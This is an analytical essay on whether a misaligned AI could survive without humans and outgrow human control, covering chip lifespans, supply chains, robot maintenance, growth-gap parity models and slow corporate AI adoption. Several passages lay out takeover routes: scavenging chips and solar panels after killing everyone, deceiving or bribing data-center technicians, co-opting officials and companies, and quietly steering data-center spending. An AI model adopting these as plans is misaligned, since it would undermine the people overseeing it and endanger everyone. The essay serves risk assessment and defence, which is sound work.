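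The most detailed records of GPU failures come from Titan, an American supercomputer that ran from 2012 to 2019. Min, Hong and colleagues (2023), in *A Spatially Correlated Competing Risks Time-to-Event Model for Supercomputer GPU Failure Data*, analysed 19,319 of its GPUs, of which 4,220 (22 percent) failed. Cooling made a large difference. Goedecke notes that more than 95 percent of the GPUs in the coolest part of the cabinets survived for three years. Newer chips draw more power and may wear out faster, but a lifespan of five to ten years seems a reasonable estimate.

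Companies usually replace chips before they break. Princeton CITP's *AI Chip Lifespans* (2025) explains that a data center with a fixed supply of electricity can earn more by using it to run newer chips, which do more work per watt. An AI that couldn't get new chips would have no such reason to discard the old ones.

If every chip factory closed tomorrow, existing AI systems would therefore keep running for years, but they would have trouble growing and would eventually have to restart chip production. A factory for advanced chips needs lithography machines, which print the circuits with light. Only one company, ASML in the Netherlands, makes the most advanced kind. Each machine has more than 100,000 parts, and about 5,000 companies supply ASML. Those companies have suppliers of their own, so keeping chip production going takes more than maintaining one factory.

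The materials also come from a few places. Most of the chip industry's very pure quartz comes from mines around Spruce Pine, a small town in North Carolina. When a hurricane closed the mines in 2024, chip production continued because companies had stockpiles and the mines soon reopened. A self-sufficient AI would have to run the mines, the quartz plants and the ships too, or find a simpler way to make chips.

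### Whether an AI that killed everyone would also die

In 2022 Yudkowsky wrote that losing to a very capable AI could look like everybody on Earth dropping dead in the same second. AI Impacts published a reply arguing that this would doom the AI too, because the power plants would stop, the chips would wear out after five to seven years, and nobody would be left who knew how to make more.

According to the article, the AI could perhaps work out how to do all this alone, but its survival would depend on skills it had never tested. Suppose it needs 200 separate skills and is 99 percent sure that it has each one. If its doubts are independent, it has only a 13 percent chance of having all 200. It could test them first, but AI Impacts thinks people would notice an AI making its own chips much more easily than they would notice it lying about its aims. It could force or persuade experts to work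 for it until it had learned their skills, but it would need the cooperation of people spread across the world.

Whether a missing skill would be fatal depends on how much time the AI has to learn it. One reader complained that the article never tries to solve the problem from the AI's side, and so overlooks ways to reduce the difficulties. The important question is how many days an AI would need people, since everyone can agree that the number is more than zero.

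In an online exchange, a commenter proposed a way for an AI to keep running after everyone has died. One AI as clever as von Neumann survives on a chip with a solar panel and two crude robots that it steers remotely. The robots collect more chips and panels from abandoned houses, and each set runs another copy of the AI. They also build more robots from scrap and repair one another. The AI keeps its chips cool and free of dust because it can't get new ones yet. Solar panels work for about 30 years, so it has decades to restart industry.

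The commenter also thought that an AI could make chips more simply than people do. The industry uses very complicated machines because they make chips cheaply. Machines that draw circuits with an electron beam are much easier to build and can draw finer lines, but they are so slow that a factory would need enormous numbers of them. No company could make money that way, but that might not matter to an AI with plenty of time and empty land.

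Another person in the exchange had argued that the grid would collapse within days and the generators would break down within weeks. They then conceded that an AI with its own solar power could probably rebuild, though slowly and painfully.

The scavenging plan is more plausible for chips and electricity than for robots. By the earlier rough assumption, the world has about ten million leading AI chips. If the AI used 100,000 at a time and each set lasted five years, the supply would last 500 years, though chips in storage would decay too. Many more chips sit in home computers, offices and machines for mining cryptocurrency, and Fortune (2025) reports that people already link such chips into networks for AI. To run on solar power, a chip that draws one kilowatt day and night would need a battery and about five kilowatts of panels, or about a dozen large ones. One copy of a current AI agent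 may need up to 20 such chips, and therefore a small solar farm, but the world already has more than two billion kilowatts of solar panels.

Robots are the weak part of the plan. The two surviving robots in the story can make coffee, but they would have to collect batteries, wire up panels and make spare motors before their own motors wore out. If they failed, the AI would have power and chips but no way to act on the world. A few thousand robots with a well-stocked workshop would have a much better chance than two.

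AI Impacts therefore seems right about an AI that killed everyone today while running in an ordinary data center. It would probably lose power within days, or within months if it rationed its fuel. The argument is weaker against an AI that prepared first. Building a secret chip factory would attract attention, but technology companies routinely buy solar panels, batteries and robots. An AI with large stocks of these could survive for years without having shown that it could make chips.

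The prospect of its own death also deters an AI only if it understands the danger and wants to survive. AI Impacts answers that an AI without long-term goals would have less reason to seek power. That is reasonable, but people sometimes start wars that destroy them because they misjudge the outcome. A modestly superhuman AI could similarly overestimate what its robots can do, and kill the people it depends on before discovering its mistake.

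### When robots could replace the maintenance workers

In their 2026 debate, Cotra and Lee disagreed by decades about when AI will become self-sufficient. Cotra thinks it might happen within five years and more likely than not will happen within ten. She expects AI companies and chip-makers to automate their own work at most a couple of years after the technology allows it. Lee gives self-sufficiency less than a 10 percent chance within 20 years. His median guess is 50 years, and he thinks there is a 10 or 20 percent chance that it will never happen.

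Lee bases his forecast partly on delivery robots, which have spread more slowly than he expected. Six years before the debate, he visited a university where Starship's robots, wheeled boxes that travel at four miles an hour, were bringing people lunch. They worked well, and he wrote that such robots would soon be everywhere. They still aren't, although the company has grown a lot. Lee suspects that the robots needed too much repair and human help for a business with thin profit margins. Waymo's driverless taxis have had a similar history. Their software could handle 99 percent of situations about ten years ago, but the remaining 1 percent took far longer than people expected.

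Factory robots already do a lot of work, but most are arms bolted to the floor. Maintaining power lines, mines and data centers involves climbing, crawling and handling objects of many shapes. Many people therefore expect self-sufficiency to require humanoid robots, which have arms and legs and can use tools and buildings designed for people. According to Cotra, companies make thousands or tens of thousands of them a year, but she and Lee agree that they are not yet very useful.

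Cotra and Lee disagree about what limits today's robots. Cotra suspects that their bodies are adequate but their control software is not, which she thinks was also true of driverless cars. If so, better AI could make existing robots useful almost at once. Lee thinks the bodies are inadequate too. A human hand is full of touch sensors and can pick up an egg without crushing it, which is much harder for a robot than dancing. Collier, who interviewed them, mentioned the roboticist Rodney Brooks's argument that engineers have no sensors that could record what a hand feels, so robots lack the data to learn from. Others reply that driverless cars make up for poor vision with lasers and radar, and that robots might make up for poor touch similarly.

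Lee worries even more about repairs. A human body can work for decades and heals its own cuts, while a prototype robot might cost a million dollars, run for an hour or two on its battery and need repairs after a few days. If a robot works for 100 hours before a motor in its elbow wears out, and other robots spend 20 hours making and fitting a new one, a fifth of all robot labour goes into repairs. If the repair takes more than 100 hours of labour, the robots can't maintain their own numbers without human help, however many there are.

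The two forecasts are closer on how fast production could grow. If factories make 10,000 humanoids this year, output doubles every year and none wear out, there will be about 10 million after ten years, 100 million after 13 and a billion after 17. Lee expects it to take 10 to 20 years to get from a working prototype to between 100 million and a billion robots. He thinks those years haven't begun, because he doesn't think a good enough prototype exists, while Cotra thinks they may have.

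She also thinks that AI might not need humanoid robots. A superintelligent AI could direct laboratory research to develop tiny machines, perhaps partly biological, that copy themselves from common materials. Lee accepts that enough clever AI would probably find some way to do without people, but says it could take decades. Aircraft outperform birds in some respects, yet nobody can build a machine that flies as efficiently as a bird and lands on a branch. A modestly superhuman AI could invent self-copying machines quickly only if it was far ahead of society in that one field, as with the molecular machinery that Yudkowsky imagined in his reply to Chollet.

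Cotra and Lee each said what would change their minds over the next two or three years. Cotra would look at how quickly robot hands improve and how many humanoids factories make. She would also like to know whether anyone could build an excellent hand for $100 million, because that would mean the obstacle was cost rather than not knowing how. If general-purpose robots made no progress, she would expect self-sufficiency to take longer. Lee would also watch the number of humanoids, but above all their price and how easy they are to repair. Millions of cheap, reliable robots with poor hands would be enough to change his mind, since people could fit machines with bigger knobs that the robots could turn.

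Lee and Cotra would interpret some evidence differently. Lee expects specialized machines to take over 95 to 99 percent of many jobs, with a person doing the rest. If that happens and few companies buy humanoid robots, he will take it as a sign that people remain essential. Cotra would count any automation of mines, power plants and chip factories as progress, whatever the robots look like. Lee's reading seems better for the question of self-sufficiency, because the last 1 percent could still involve many people. One percent of the world's workers is about 35 million.

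### Control over people who keep working

Even if an AI needed people alive to maintain it, it would not need them to be free. Cotra thinks AI systems could plausibly take over the world and keep firm control of it while people still did essential physical work. She warns against waiting for self-sufficient AI before developing ways to control AI. The ways an AI could gain control of a company or a government all leave the workers alive, and most leave them in their jobs.

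A necessary worker can have little power. People depended on horses for farming, transport and war for thousands of years and gave them food and shelter, but horses never gained any say in how people lived. When engines replaced them, the number of horses and mules in the United States fell from about 26 million around 1920 to about 3 million in 1960. People have a great advantage over horses because they can understand their position and refuse as a group to work, but they would first have to know that an AI was in control and agree to act.

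The effect of refusing to maintain AI depends on which workers refuse. Chip factory workers could strike for a year without shutting down any existing AI. Power plant workers could stop an AI within hours, but they would also cut off power to hospitals, water pumps and their own homes. Data center technicians could shut it down in minutes with little harm to anyone else, though an AI with copies elsewhere would survive. These technicians therefore have the most leverage, but there are few of them, and an AI could try to bribe, deceive or replace them.

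Cotra guesses that tens of millions of people now do work that existing AI systems need. She asked Lee whether that number could fall to a thousand unskilled people who wore head cameras and took instructions from an AI through earpieces. Lee agreed that an AI could in theory run a society this way ten years or more before robots could do everything, though he hoped people would not stand for it. But he thought it would still need tens of millions of people, because someone has to be in Chile to work a mine there, and someone has to be able to climb a pole to fix a broken cable.

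The number of essential workers affects how an AI could keep control. To rule tens of millions of workers in many countries, it would need something like a government, with police and public support. If it needed only a thousand, it could house them on one site and guard them with a few machines, or find volunteers. If the number started at 30 million and halved every year, it would reach a thousand after about 15 years. The danger would grow throughout that time, even though AI would still not be self-sufficient by Cotra's definition.

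Cotra would like researchers to map everything that AI production depends on, from mines to chip factories, and record which tasks people still do. Each year, they could then estimate how many people could die before the AI systems were disrupted. These estimates would show people's protection shrinking long before any AI could do without them, and would also show which jobs to deliberately reserve for people.

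## How fast a small AI-controlled share could outgrow the human share

Robots that could replace miners, electricians and chip technicians could keep existing AI running and also build new mines, power plants and chip factories. An AI that controlled these robots could gain power without taking anything from anyone. The second half of premise 4 is that an AI could not quickly outgrow people in this way. Whether this is true depends partly on how much people own at the start, but mostly on how fast each side's resources grow.

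### The head start and the growth gap

Let H be the resources that people control and A the resources that AI controls. If H grows at a constant yearly rate h, and A at a constant yearly rate a, then after t years

H = H₀ × e^(ht) and A = A₀ × e^(at)

where H₀ and A₀ are the starting amounts. Dividing the second equation by the first gives

A/H = (A₀/H₀) × e^(gt)

Here g stands for a − h, the *growth gap*, which is the difference between the yearly growth rates of AI-controlled and human-controlled resources. The two sides are equal when A/H reaches 1. Setting it to 1 and taking logarithms gives the number of years until parity:

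T = ln(H₀/A₀) ÷ g

If AI starts with 1 percent of all resources, people have 99 times as much, and ln 99 is about 4.6. AI then reaches parity in about 46 years if its growth rate exceeds people's by 0.10 per year, and in about 4.6 years if the gap is 1.0. Because these rates compound continuously, AI's resources double relative to people's about every seven years at a gap of 0.10 and about every eight months at a gap of 1.0.

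The table gives the years until parity for other starting shares.

| AI's starting share | Gap of 0.10 | Gap of 0.30 | Gap of 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 percent | 22 | 7.3 | 2.2 |
| 1 percent | 46 | 15 | 4.6 |
| 0.1 percent | 69 | 23 | 6.9 |
| 0.01 percent | 92 | 31 | 9.2 |

The time AI takes to catch up depends much more on the growth gap than on the size of the human lead. Making the lead ten times larger adds 23 years at a gap of 0.10, but only 2.3 years at a gap of 1.0. Halving the gap doubles the time. To get the same delay by owning more, people who start with 99 times as much as AI would have to start with 9,801 times as much.

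Most of the change comes late. With a gap of 1.0, an AI share of 1 percent grows to 3 percent after one year, 17 percent after three and 60 percent after five. Someone who checked only the totals might see little to worry about for the first two years. People might also be getting richer throughout, since their resources can grow while their share falls.

An AI's capital could grow faster than people's even if the AI were no smarter, because it could reinvest more of its returns. If capital earns 10 percent a year and people spend seven-tenths of that on food, travel and medicine, their holdings grow by 3 percent a year. An AI that reinvested everything would grow its holdings by 10 percent a year, and its share of all capital would rise from 1 percent to half in about 70 years. That is slow enough for people to respond, so the danger comes from growth gaps much larger than a higher savings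 rate alone would produce.

### Seizure, trade and taxes

The model leaves out any interaction between the two sides, but an AI could take assets from humans, for example through fraud or persuasion. If it gained control of enough companies to raise its share from 1 percent to 10 percent, it would save 24 years of growth at a gap of 0.10, but only 2.4 years at a gap of 1.0. Fraud and persuasion would therefore help a slow-growing AI most.

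Trade usually narrows the gap. An AI-run factory that sells cheap solar panels makes its customers richer, so humans' resources grow faster too. But an AI that wanted to keep its lead could refuse to sell the machines that make the panels. Britain tried something similar by banning exports of many textile machines until 1843.

People could also tax a fraction τ of what AI controls each year and add the proceeds to their own resources. AI's resources would then grow at the rate a − τ, and people's at h + τA/H. AI's share stops rising when these rates are equal, at 1 − τ/g of the total. With a gap g of 0.10, a tax of 5 percent a year would keep AI's share from passing half. With a gap of 1.0, the tax would have to be 50 percent a year, and people would have to keep collecting it from an AI with nearly as many resources as they had.

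### The world's capital and the AI industry's part of it

The consulting firm McKinsey estimates that the world's real assets, including real estate, infrastructure, machinery and intellectual property, were worth $620 trillion in 2025. That is about five times the year's world output, which was $118 trillion according to *Gross Domestic Product for World* (2026) in the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis's FRED database.

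Much of the $620 trillion would be of little use to people trying to outbuild an AI. Real estate is the largest part, and an apartment in Sydney is expensive mainly because of its location. National figures that exclude land are lower but hard to add up. The United States had about $92 trillion of buildings, equipment and other produced assets in 2024, according to FRED's *Changes in Net Stock of Produced Assets* (2025). FRED's *Capital stock at Current Purchasing Power Parities for China* (2026) puts China's capital stock at $172 trillion in 2023, but that figure is adjusted for China's lower prices, so the two aren't comparable.

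The AI industry accounts for very little of the world's real assets. Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft expect to spend between $720 billion and $740 billion on capital projects in 2026 (Fitzgerald 2026, *Follow the CAPEX*). Most of this is for data centers and the chips in them, though Amazon also builds warehouses. The higher figure is 0.12 percent of the world's real assets. Everything the four companies have ever invested comes to a little over $2 trillion, or about 0.3 percent.

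People own all of these data centers and can sell them or switch them off, so an AI's own share is close to zero. The formula applies only once an AI has secure control of something. If it gained control of everything the four companies bought in 2026, it would reach parity after 67 years at a growth gap of 0.10 and after 6.7 years at a gap of 1.0. If only a quarter of the world's real assets were useful for building more, those times would fall to 53 and 5.3 years. A large error in the estimate of the world's capital would therefore change the time to parity less than a modest change in the growth gap would.

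The resources humans hold are growing slowly. Household wealth rose by $40 trillion in 2025, but McKinsey attributes only a fifth of that to net new investment and the rest to higher prices. The new investment was about $8 trillion, or 1.3 percent of the world's real assets. Individual countries can grow much faster. China's capital stock rose by 41 percent between 2019 and 2023 on FRED's measure, equivalent to a constant rate of 0.086 a year. A gap of 1.0 would be more than ten times the rate China achieved in one of history's biggest building programs.

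Spending on AI is growing at closer to that rate. Fitzgerald puts the four companies' investment in the third quarter of 2026 at over $210 billion, 84 percent more than a year earlier. But they can expand this quickly partly because they draw on the rest of the economy. According to PYMNTS's *Big Tech Doubles Capital Spending as AI Buyers Look for a Payoff*, these companies and Oracle spent $31.8 billion more in their latest quarter than their operations brought in, and all except Microsoft had to use reserves or raise money. An AI could not keep up this pace unless its own earnings were enormous or investors trusted it with their savings.

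### Whether people could copy what an AI does

If an AI found a way to double its factories every year, people might use the same method, and they would start with many more factories. Paul Christiano's *The strategy-stealing assumption* (2019) examines the assumption that whatever an AI with its own goals could do to gain long-run influence, a group of people with similar resources could do something equivalent. The assumption also requires that the influence people gain be flexible, so that they can decide later how to use it.

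The name comes from games such as Hex, in which an extra move never hurts a player. If the second player had a strategy that always won, the first player could make any opening move and then use that strategy to win. The two players can't both win, so the second player has no such strategy.

Christiano built on an argument by Jessica Taylor, another AI researcher. If an AI controls 1 percent of the world's resources, the people who control the other 99 percent can divide into 99 groups that each control 1 percent. If each group gains influence as effectively as the AI does, people as a whole keep 99 percent. In the growth model, the gap in growth rates is then zero, and the AI never reaches parity.

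The assumption would make the accumulated stock a very strong protection, since people would keep their share for as long as they kept copying. When the writer Wei Dai suggested that it was really a goal for researchers, Christiano replied that he had meant it as an assumption for the sake of argument, and agreed that the goal could use a better name.

He also listed many ways it could fail. The most important is that people may not know how to build AI systems that reliably do what they want. People can't carry out a plan that takes superhuman thinking unless they have a superhuman AI they can trust. Without one, they could own 99 percent of the factories and still lose ground every year because the other AI managed its factories better.

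People also need food, clean air and protection from disease, while an AI needs only its machines. An AI could threaten to release a deadly virus, and people could not make an equivalent threat. Caring about survival can be a disadvantage even when both sides are equally strong. In one example, whichever side attacks first has a 60 percent chance of winning, and otherwise the war destroys both. People value winning at 3, living under the AI at 2 and destruction at 0, while the AI values winning at 3 and everything else at 0. People can expect 1.8 from attacking first, 1.2 from waiting until the AI attacks, and 2 from surrendering. They do best to surrender, because attacking as the AI would risks destruction, which matters much more to them than to the AI.

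Christiano accepted that an AI might care more about the distant future than people do, but thought this would give it only a one-time advantage. Dai answered that people could still lose much of what they might have had. Christiano was particularly worried that people would hand their resources to an AI because it seemed like a good idea at the time. This would break the assumption even if researchers had solved the technical problems.

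Dai's main objection was that people may not understand a complicated strategy well enough to copy it. An AI assistant that does only what its owner currently wants will repeat her mistakes, but she has less control over one that ignores them. Christiano replied that the owner does not have to choose the strategy. Instead of telling an AI to start a car company, she could tell it to make money and ensure that she remains in control of the company and its profits. That seems a good answer if she can check whether she is still in control, but she could be wrong about this, just as the Bengali bankers who supported the East India Company's plot presumably thought they were investing in their own influence.

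Copying has to begin early to help much. In the example with a gap of 1.0, people who match the AI's growth rate after three years keep 83 percent of all resources from then on. If they match it only after five years, they keep 40 percent.

### Factories that build factories

The largest growth gaps anyone has seriously proposed come from machines that make more machines. Forethought, a research organization that studies the effects of advanced AI, calls this an *industrial explosion*. *When will AI transform the physical world?*, by Forethought researchers Davidson and MacAskill, describes three phases. First AI directs human workers, then robots and automated factories reproduce without human labour, and finally machines build things atom by atom.

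Davidson and Rose Hadshar gave rough numbers for these phases in *The Industrial Explosion* (2025). They argued that AI-directed human workers could raise physical output tenfold within a few years, that robot factories could then double in number about once a year with existing physical technology, and that tiny machines might eventually copy themselves in days or weeks. If human resources stayed constant, a rival that started with 0.1 percent as much and doubled every week would match them in ten weeks.

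Growth could also speed up, because manufacturers usually get better at making something as they make more of it. Going from 1 percent to parity takes about seven doublings. If the first took a year and each later one took 20 percent less time than the one before, all seven would take about four years instead of seven.

Davidson and MacAskill think the case for growth that feeds on itself is stronger for physical industry than for software. One reason to agree is that a second identical factory can produce as much as the first without any new ideas, whereas a second team of programmers may only rediscover what the first found.

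Doubling every year would still be far beyond what today's economy can do. The world's output in 2025 was about 19 percent of the value of its real assets. If people had consumed nothing and invested all of it, those assets would have grown by 19 percent, minus whatever wore out. To double in a year, a robot economy would have to produce about five times as much per dollar of capital. The real difference is smaller, because robots need no houses and can work day and night. A car plant may ship cars worth more than the plant itself every year, but much of their value comes from parts that other factories make, and a self-copying economy would have to copy those factories too.

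*Toward deep automation*, an essay on manufacturing, also expects AI to greatly expand production and lower its cost. But it calls the idea of humanoid robots simply replacing factory workers cartoonish, and says machines can make more machines without hordes of robots. If so, the slow progress of humanoid robots is weaker evidence against an industrial explosion than it seems, because more specialized machines could do much of the work.

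### The slowest input

Many economists would expect something in short supply to slow this growth. The World Bank cites a result by Smulders and van Soest (2023) that when inputs can't easily replace one another, the slowest-growing one ultimately determines how fast an economy grows. The World Bank was discussing natural resources, but the reasoning also applies to robots.

A simple formula shows why. Let R be the number of robots and N the supply of everything they can't replace, such as copper, land or building permits. Both start at 1, and output is

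Y = 2 ÷ (1/R + 1/N)

Output also starts at 1. If R rises to 10 while N stays the same, output rises only to 1.8. With a thousand times as many robots, output is still slightly below 2, because the N term, which makes up half of the initial sum in the brackets, never changes. The industrial explosion therefore depends on whether robots can also increase the supply of N or find a way to do without it.

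Even the richest companies face such shortages. Fitzgerald reports that Microsoft cut its planned spending for 2026 by $5 billion because other firms delivered capacity late.

Construction time also limits growth. Suppose each factory can make the equipment for one new factory a year. If new factories could start work at once, their number would grow at a rate of 1.0 a year. If permits, construction and testing took two years, the factories opening each year would use equipment made two years earlier, when there were fewer factories to make it. The growth rate g would then satisfy g = e^(−2g), which gives about 0.43. An AI that started with 1 percent of resources would need 11 years to reach parity instead of 4.6, assuming that human resources stood still. Part of this delay is physical, since concrete has to set, and part is institutional, since officials have to approve the plans. An AI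 that controlled its own territory could avoid only the institutional part.

The argument that slow inputs would limit an AI's growth is weaker than it first appears when the AI starts small. If human resources stay constant while AI grows from 0.1 percent of the world's resources to parity with humans, AI's resources grow a thousandfold but the world's total only doubles. Natural resources could probably support twice today's industry, so the planet's limits might not stop an AI until long after parity. The shortages most likely to slow it early on are of specialized goods, such as chip-making machines, whose makers can't expand quickly.

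The effect of a shortage also depends on who owns the scarce input. If people owned the copper mines and an AI had to buy from them, a shortage would raise the price of copper and turn part of the AI's growth into human income. But people would receive that income only while the AI respected their ownership. Because a shortage makes the mines more profitable, it also gives the AI more reason to steal them, or to buy them from owners who need cash and don't see why the mines will matter.

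These arguments make weekly doubling seem very unlikely for a modestly superhuman AI, because growing that fast would need a kind of manufacturing nobody has invented. Yearly doubling is harder to rule out, but would first require robots that can do nearly all industrial work, including repairs. Until such robots exist, an AI has to rely on human workers and suppliers to build things, and they can work for its competitors too.

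### Building compared with co-opting

Building is slow at first because growth is proportional to what the builder already has. An AI that starts with $1 billion of equipment and doubles it every year adds only $1 billion in the first year. Co-opting has no such limit, since one persuaded official or stolen password can give an AI the use of assets a million times larger than its own. But a deceived owner may find out and take everything back, whereas new equipment that the AI fully controls remains useful.

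Building a large data center is also harder to hide, because it needs a grid connection or its own power plant, and anybody can see its cooling equipment in satellite pictures. Influence over a company that already builds data centers may leave no visible trace. Finance.ua's *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ*, which relays a *Financial Times* report, says SpaceX plans to spend $278 billion in 2027 on its Colossus data centers in Tennessee. Another building on that site would surprise no one, and an AI that influenced where 1% of the money went would direct $2.78 billion.

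Both routes depend on human consent for as long as people do the physical work. A builder needs people to sell it land, approve its plans, connect its electricity and usually lend it money. Investors can already slow the AI industry. In a November 2026 survey reported by PYMNTS, 52 percent of fund managers expected at least one large AI company to announce a spending cut within six months. Co-opting needs the consent of fewer people, and an AI may get it by lying. Robots that could maintain and copy themselves would remove the need for workers' consent, but the AI would still have to get the first ones from people.

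An AI would therefore probably combine the two, first gaining influence over people who control a lot of resources and then helping them build. Davidson and MacAskill discuss whether one country could outgrow the rest of the world this way. They suggest that authoritarian governments might have an advantage, and that one could develop advanced AI late and still win the industrial race. A country with a fifth of the world's resources needs only two doublings to equal everyone else if they stand still, while an AI that starts with 0.1 percent needs ten. People would own the country's factories throughout, and its government would want the AI running them to build as fast as it could.

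## How slowly organizations take up AI, and whom the delay helps

Premise 5 holds that humans who use AI tools narrow the gap between themselves and an AI. Grace supports this by arguing that a human who competes with an AI will have other AI systems to help, whereas people usually compare the AI with a human alone. For example, an AI that made pictures on its own initiative would be much faster than an artist of 2015, but perhaps hardly faster than an artist of late 2022, who could use an image generator.

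Grace argues that if the gap between people with tools and an autonomous AI is smaller, people will lose control more slowly and can do more about it, for example by subsidizing human involvement. She doesn't claim that people with tools would beat the AI.

Grace also allows that an autonomous system keeps some advantages. There may be no tool that does the same job, perhaps because developers can't train a capable system without it acquiring goals of its own. An autonomous system can also take the purpose of the whole job into account, so it may make better choices along the way than a tool that handles one part. And it can use its abilities without consulting anything, though Grace thinks this matters mostly for quick, minor tasks. Someone who is good at mental arithmetic may buy cheaper groceries, but has no advantage when making a large investment, because anyone would use a calculator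 for that.

Suppose it takes two minutes to ask an AI a question and read the answer. A manager who makes one big decision a week would lose almost no time, but one who makes 200 small decisions a day would spend nearly seven hours a day consulting the AI. Grace therefore imagines a world in which autonomous AI does best in fast-changing situations, while people with tools still do most of the advanced science.

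Her argument assumes that people continually have such tools. People also have to use the tools, since an image generator doesn't help an artist who has never opened it. *Adoption lag* is the time between a technology becoming available and organizations using it widely and well.

### Electric motors in American factories

*AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, divides this lag into steps. Someone invents a method, such as the large language model. Companies turn it into products, and people and firms decide to use them. Finally, organizations may have to reorganize around the technology to get most of the benefit. The economic historian Paul David made the electric motor the best-known example of how long this can take, beginning with *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990).

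*From Shafts to Wires* (Devine, 1983) describes how factories worked before electricity. A steam engine or water wheel turned long steel shafts under the ceiling, and leather belts connected the shafts to the machines, which had to stand in rows below. All the shafts turned all day, even when few machines were in use. If a shaft broke, work stopped throughout the room.

American factories took decades to adopt electric motors widely. Electricity probably first drove factory machines in 1883, and Frank Sprague introduced the first reliable motors of more than one horsepower two years later. But at the end of the 1880s, electric motors still supplied well under half a percent of the mechanical power capacity in American manufacturing, according to *Understanding Digital Technology's Evolution and the Path of Measured Productivity Growth* (David, 2000). Their share was about 5 percent in 1899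 and 11 percent in 1904. They overtook steam only around 1920, and their share reached 78 percent in 1929.

Factory owners had good reasons to delay switching to electricity. In large plants, steam was cheaper at first. *The Dynamo, the Computer, and ChatGPT*, published by Faster, Please!, quotes David's main explanation, that it was unprofitable to replace factories that still worked and were suited to steam or water power.

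Many owners who did buy motors gained little, because they replaced the steam engine and kept the shafts. In a textile mill at Taftville, Connecticut, a single motor in the basement drove 1,200 looms. Later, factories gave each group of machines its own motor and short shaft, and eventually each machine its own motor. They could then arrange the machines in the order of the work and run only the ones they needed.

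The large gains came with this last change. David and Wright (2003), in *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity*, found that American manufacturing output, relative to the labour and capital used, grew by less than 1 percent a year for about three decades, then by more than 5 percent a year between 1919 and 1929. In Devine's figures, output per hour of work rose 28 percent in the twenty years to 1919 and 72 percent in the next ten.

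Part of this pattern is arithmetic. If adoption follows an S-shaped curve, the share of factories that switch each year is proportional to p × (1 − p), where p is the share that have already switched. This product is 0.0475 when 5 percent have switched and 0.25 when half have, so average productivity rises about five times as fast at the halfway point.

David warned against using the case as a timetable for computers, because their spread would depend on business and government decisions that nobody had yet made. Factories in the 1920s were also mechanizing how they moved materials, so motors were not the only cause of their productivity gains.

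His explanation complicates the argument that accumulated capital protects people. Factory owners were slow to change because they already had factories, whereas a newcomer could build for electric motors from the start. AI seems similar, since *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) found that younger firms use it more. So what people already own gives them a lead over an AI, but may also make them slower to adopt the tools they would need to keep that lead.

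### How long technologies take to spread

*An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (Comin and Hobijn, 2010) estimated how long 166 countries took to adopt 15 technologies over two centuries. On average, countries adopted a technology 45 years after its invention, and they adopted newer technologies faster. *How do new technologies diffuse*, a paper from the World Intellectual Property Organization, extended the method to 31 technologies, including recent digital ones, and found an average lag of 41 years.

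These averages cover poor countries as well as rich ones, and they measure when a technology arrives. Arrival times matter little for AI, because people in most countries can use a new model within days of its release. Marginal Revolution's *If technology has arrived everywhere, why has income diverged?* (2018) discusses research by Comin and Mestieri that separates when a technology arrives from how much people then use it. Cotton-spinning machines took 130 years on average to reach other countries. Arrival times in rich and poor countries have since converged, but the difference in how intensively they use technologies has grown, and this accounts for the widening of the income gap in the twentieth century.

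Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI's large economic effects to take decades, even if AI methods improve arbitrarily fast. People have to change their working habits, and much of what an organization knows is unwritten, so each organization may have to learn by its own trial and error. Where mistakes are dangerous, testing slows adoption further. The software company Epic sold hospitals a tool to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The tool did well in internal tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. It relied partly on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which is no use for warning that doctor.

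Narayanan and Kapoor are convincing about how slowly hospitals take up AI. But AI could do some of the adapting itself. An AI agent can rewrite a firm's software to work with other agents, whereas an electric motor couldn't redesign the factory. Their view that AI's risks come mainly from its use in the economy rather than from its development also seems doubtful, because the agents that got into outside computer systems in 2026 didn't need hospitals or banks to adopt them first.

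### How many firms use AI in 2026

Estimates of how many firms use AI range from a quarter to nine in ten, mostly because they count different things. The U.S. Census Bureau surveys a representative sample of American businesses every two weeks, and Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks* lists the results. *AI adoption in 2026* (Benaich, 2026) compares them with payment records from the finance company Ramp and with a McKinsey survey of 1,719 people in 97 countries, more than a third of them at organizations with revenue above $1 billion. Ramp's figures for October cover more than 85,000 American companies (Inc. Russia, 2026). Yotzov and colleagues surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in four rich countries. Goldman Sachs surveyed 2,473 people who had been through its program for small businesses, according to The Tribune's *AI adoption among US small businesses reaches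 86 pc* (2026).

| Whose figure | Share using AI | What counts as using it |
|---|---|---|
| Census Bureau, to November 1, 2026 | 25.0% | The business used AI in any function in the past two weeks |
| Ramp, October 2026 | 56.8% | A Ramp customer paid for an AI product that month |
| Yotzov and colleagues, early 2026 | 69% | An executive says the firm actively uses AI |
| Goldman Sachs, August 2026 | 86% | A graduate of its program says the business uses AI |
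| McKinsey, May–June 2026 | Nearly 90% | A respondent says the organization regularly uses AI in at least one function |

The Census figure is the best guide to American businesses in general. The St. Louis Fed's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) reports that more than half of all businesses pay for AI, but its figure comes from Ramp's customers, who are unusually comfortable with digital tools. The Census figure, however, gives a bakery with three employees the same weight as a bank with 50,000. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper, found that the 18 percent of firms that used AI last winter employed 32 percent of workers.

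The share of American businesses that told the Census Bureau they use AI rose from 17.3 percent in mid-November 2025 to 24.6 percent in early October 2026. At that pace, it would reach half in about three years. Earlier figures aren't comparable, because until November 2025 the Bureau asked only about AI used in producing goods or services. The question changed again in October 2026, when an executive order made the Bureau ask businesses whether they use "Super Intelligence or SI", with a note that this used to be called AI (Willison 2026, *The U.S. Census Bureau and "Super Intelligence"*). The new wording doesn't seem to have changed the answers much so far.

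Workers are ahead of their employers in using AI. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026) reports that about 41 percent of individuals said they used generative AI for work in November 2025, more than twice the share of firms.

Most firms that use AI have not changed much to do so. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* found that 57 percent of them used it in three or fewer business functions, such as marketing or finance, and that two-thirds used it only to help people with their tasks. The executives in the study by Yotzov and colleagues used AI an average of 1.5 hours a week, and nine in ten reported no effect on their firm's productivity or employment over the previous three years. Only 15 percent of businesses in Goldman Sachs' survey had fully integrated AI into their main operations.

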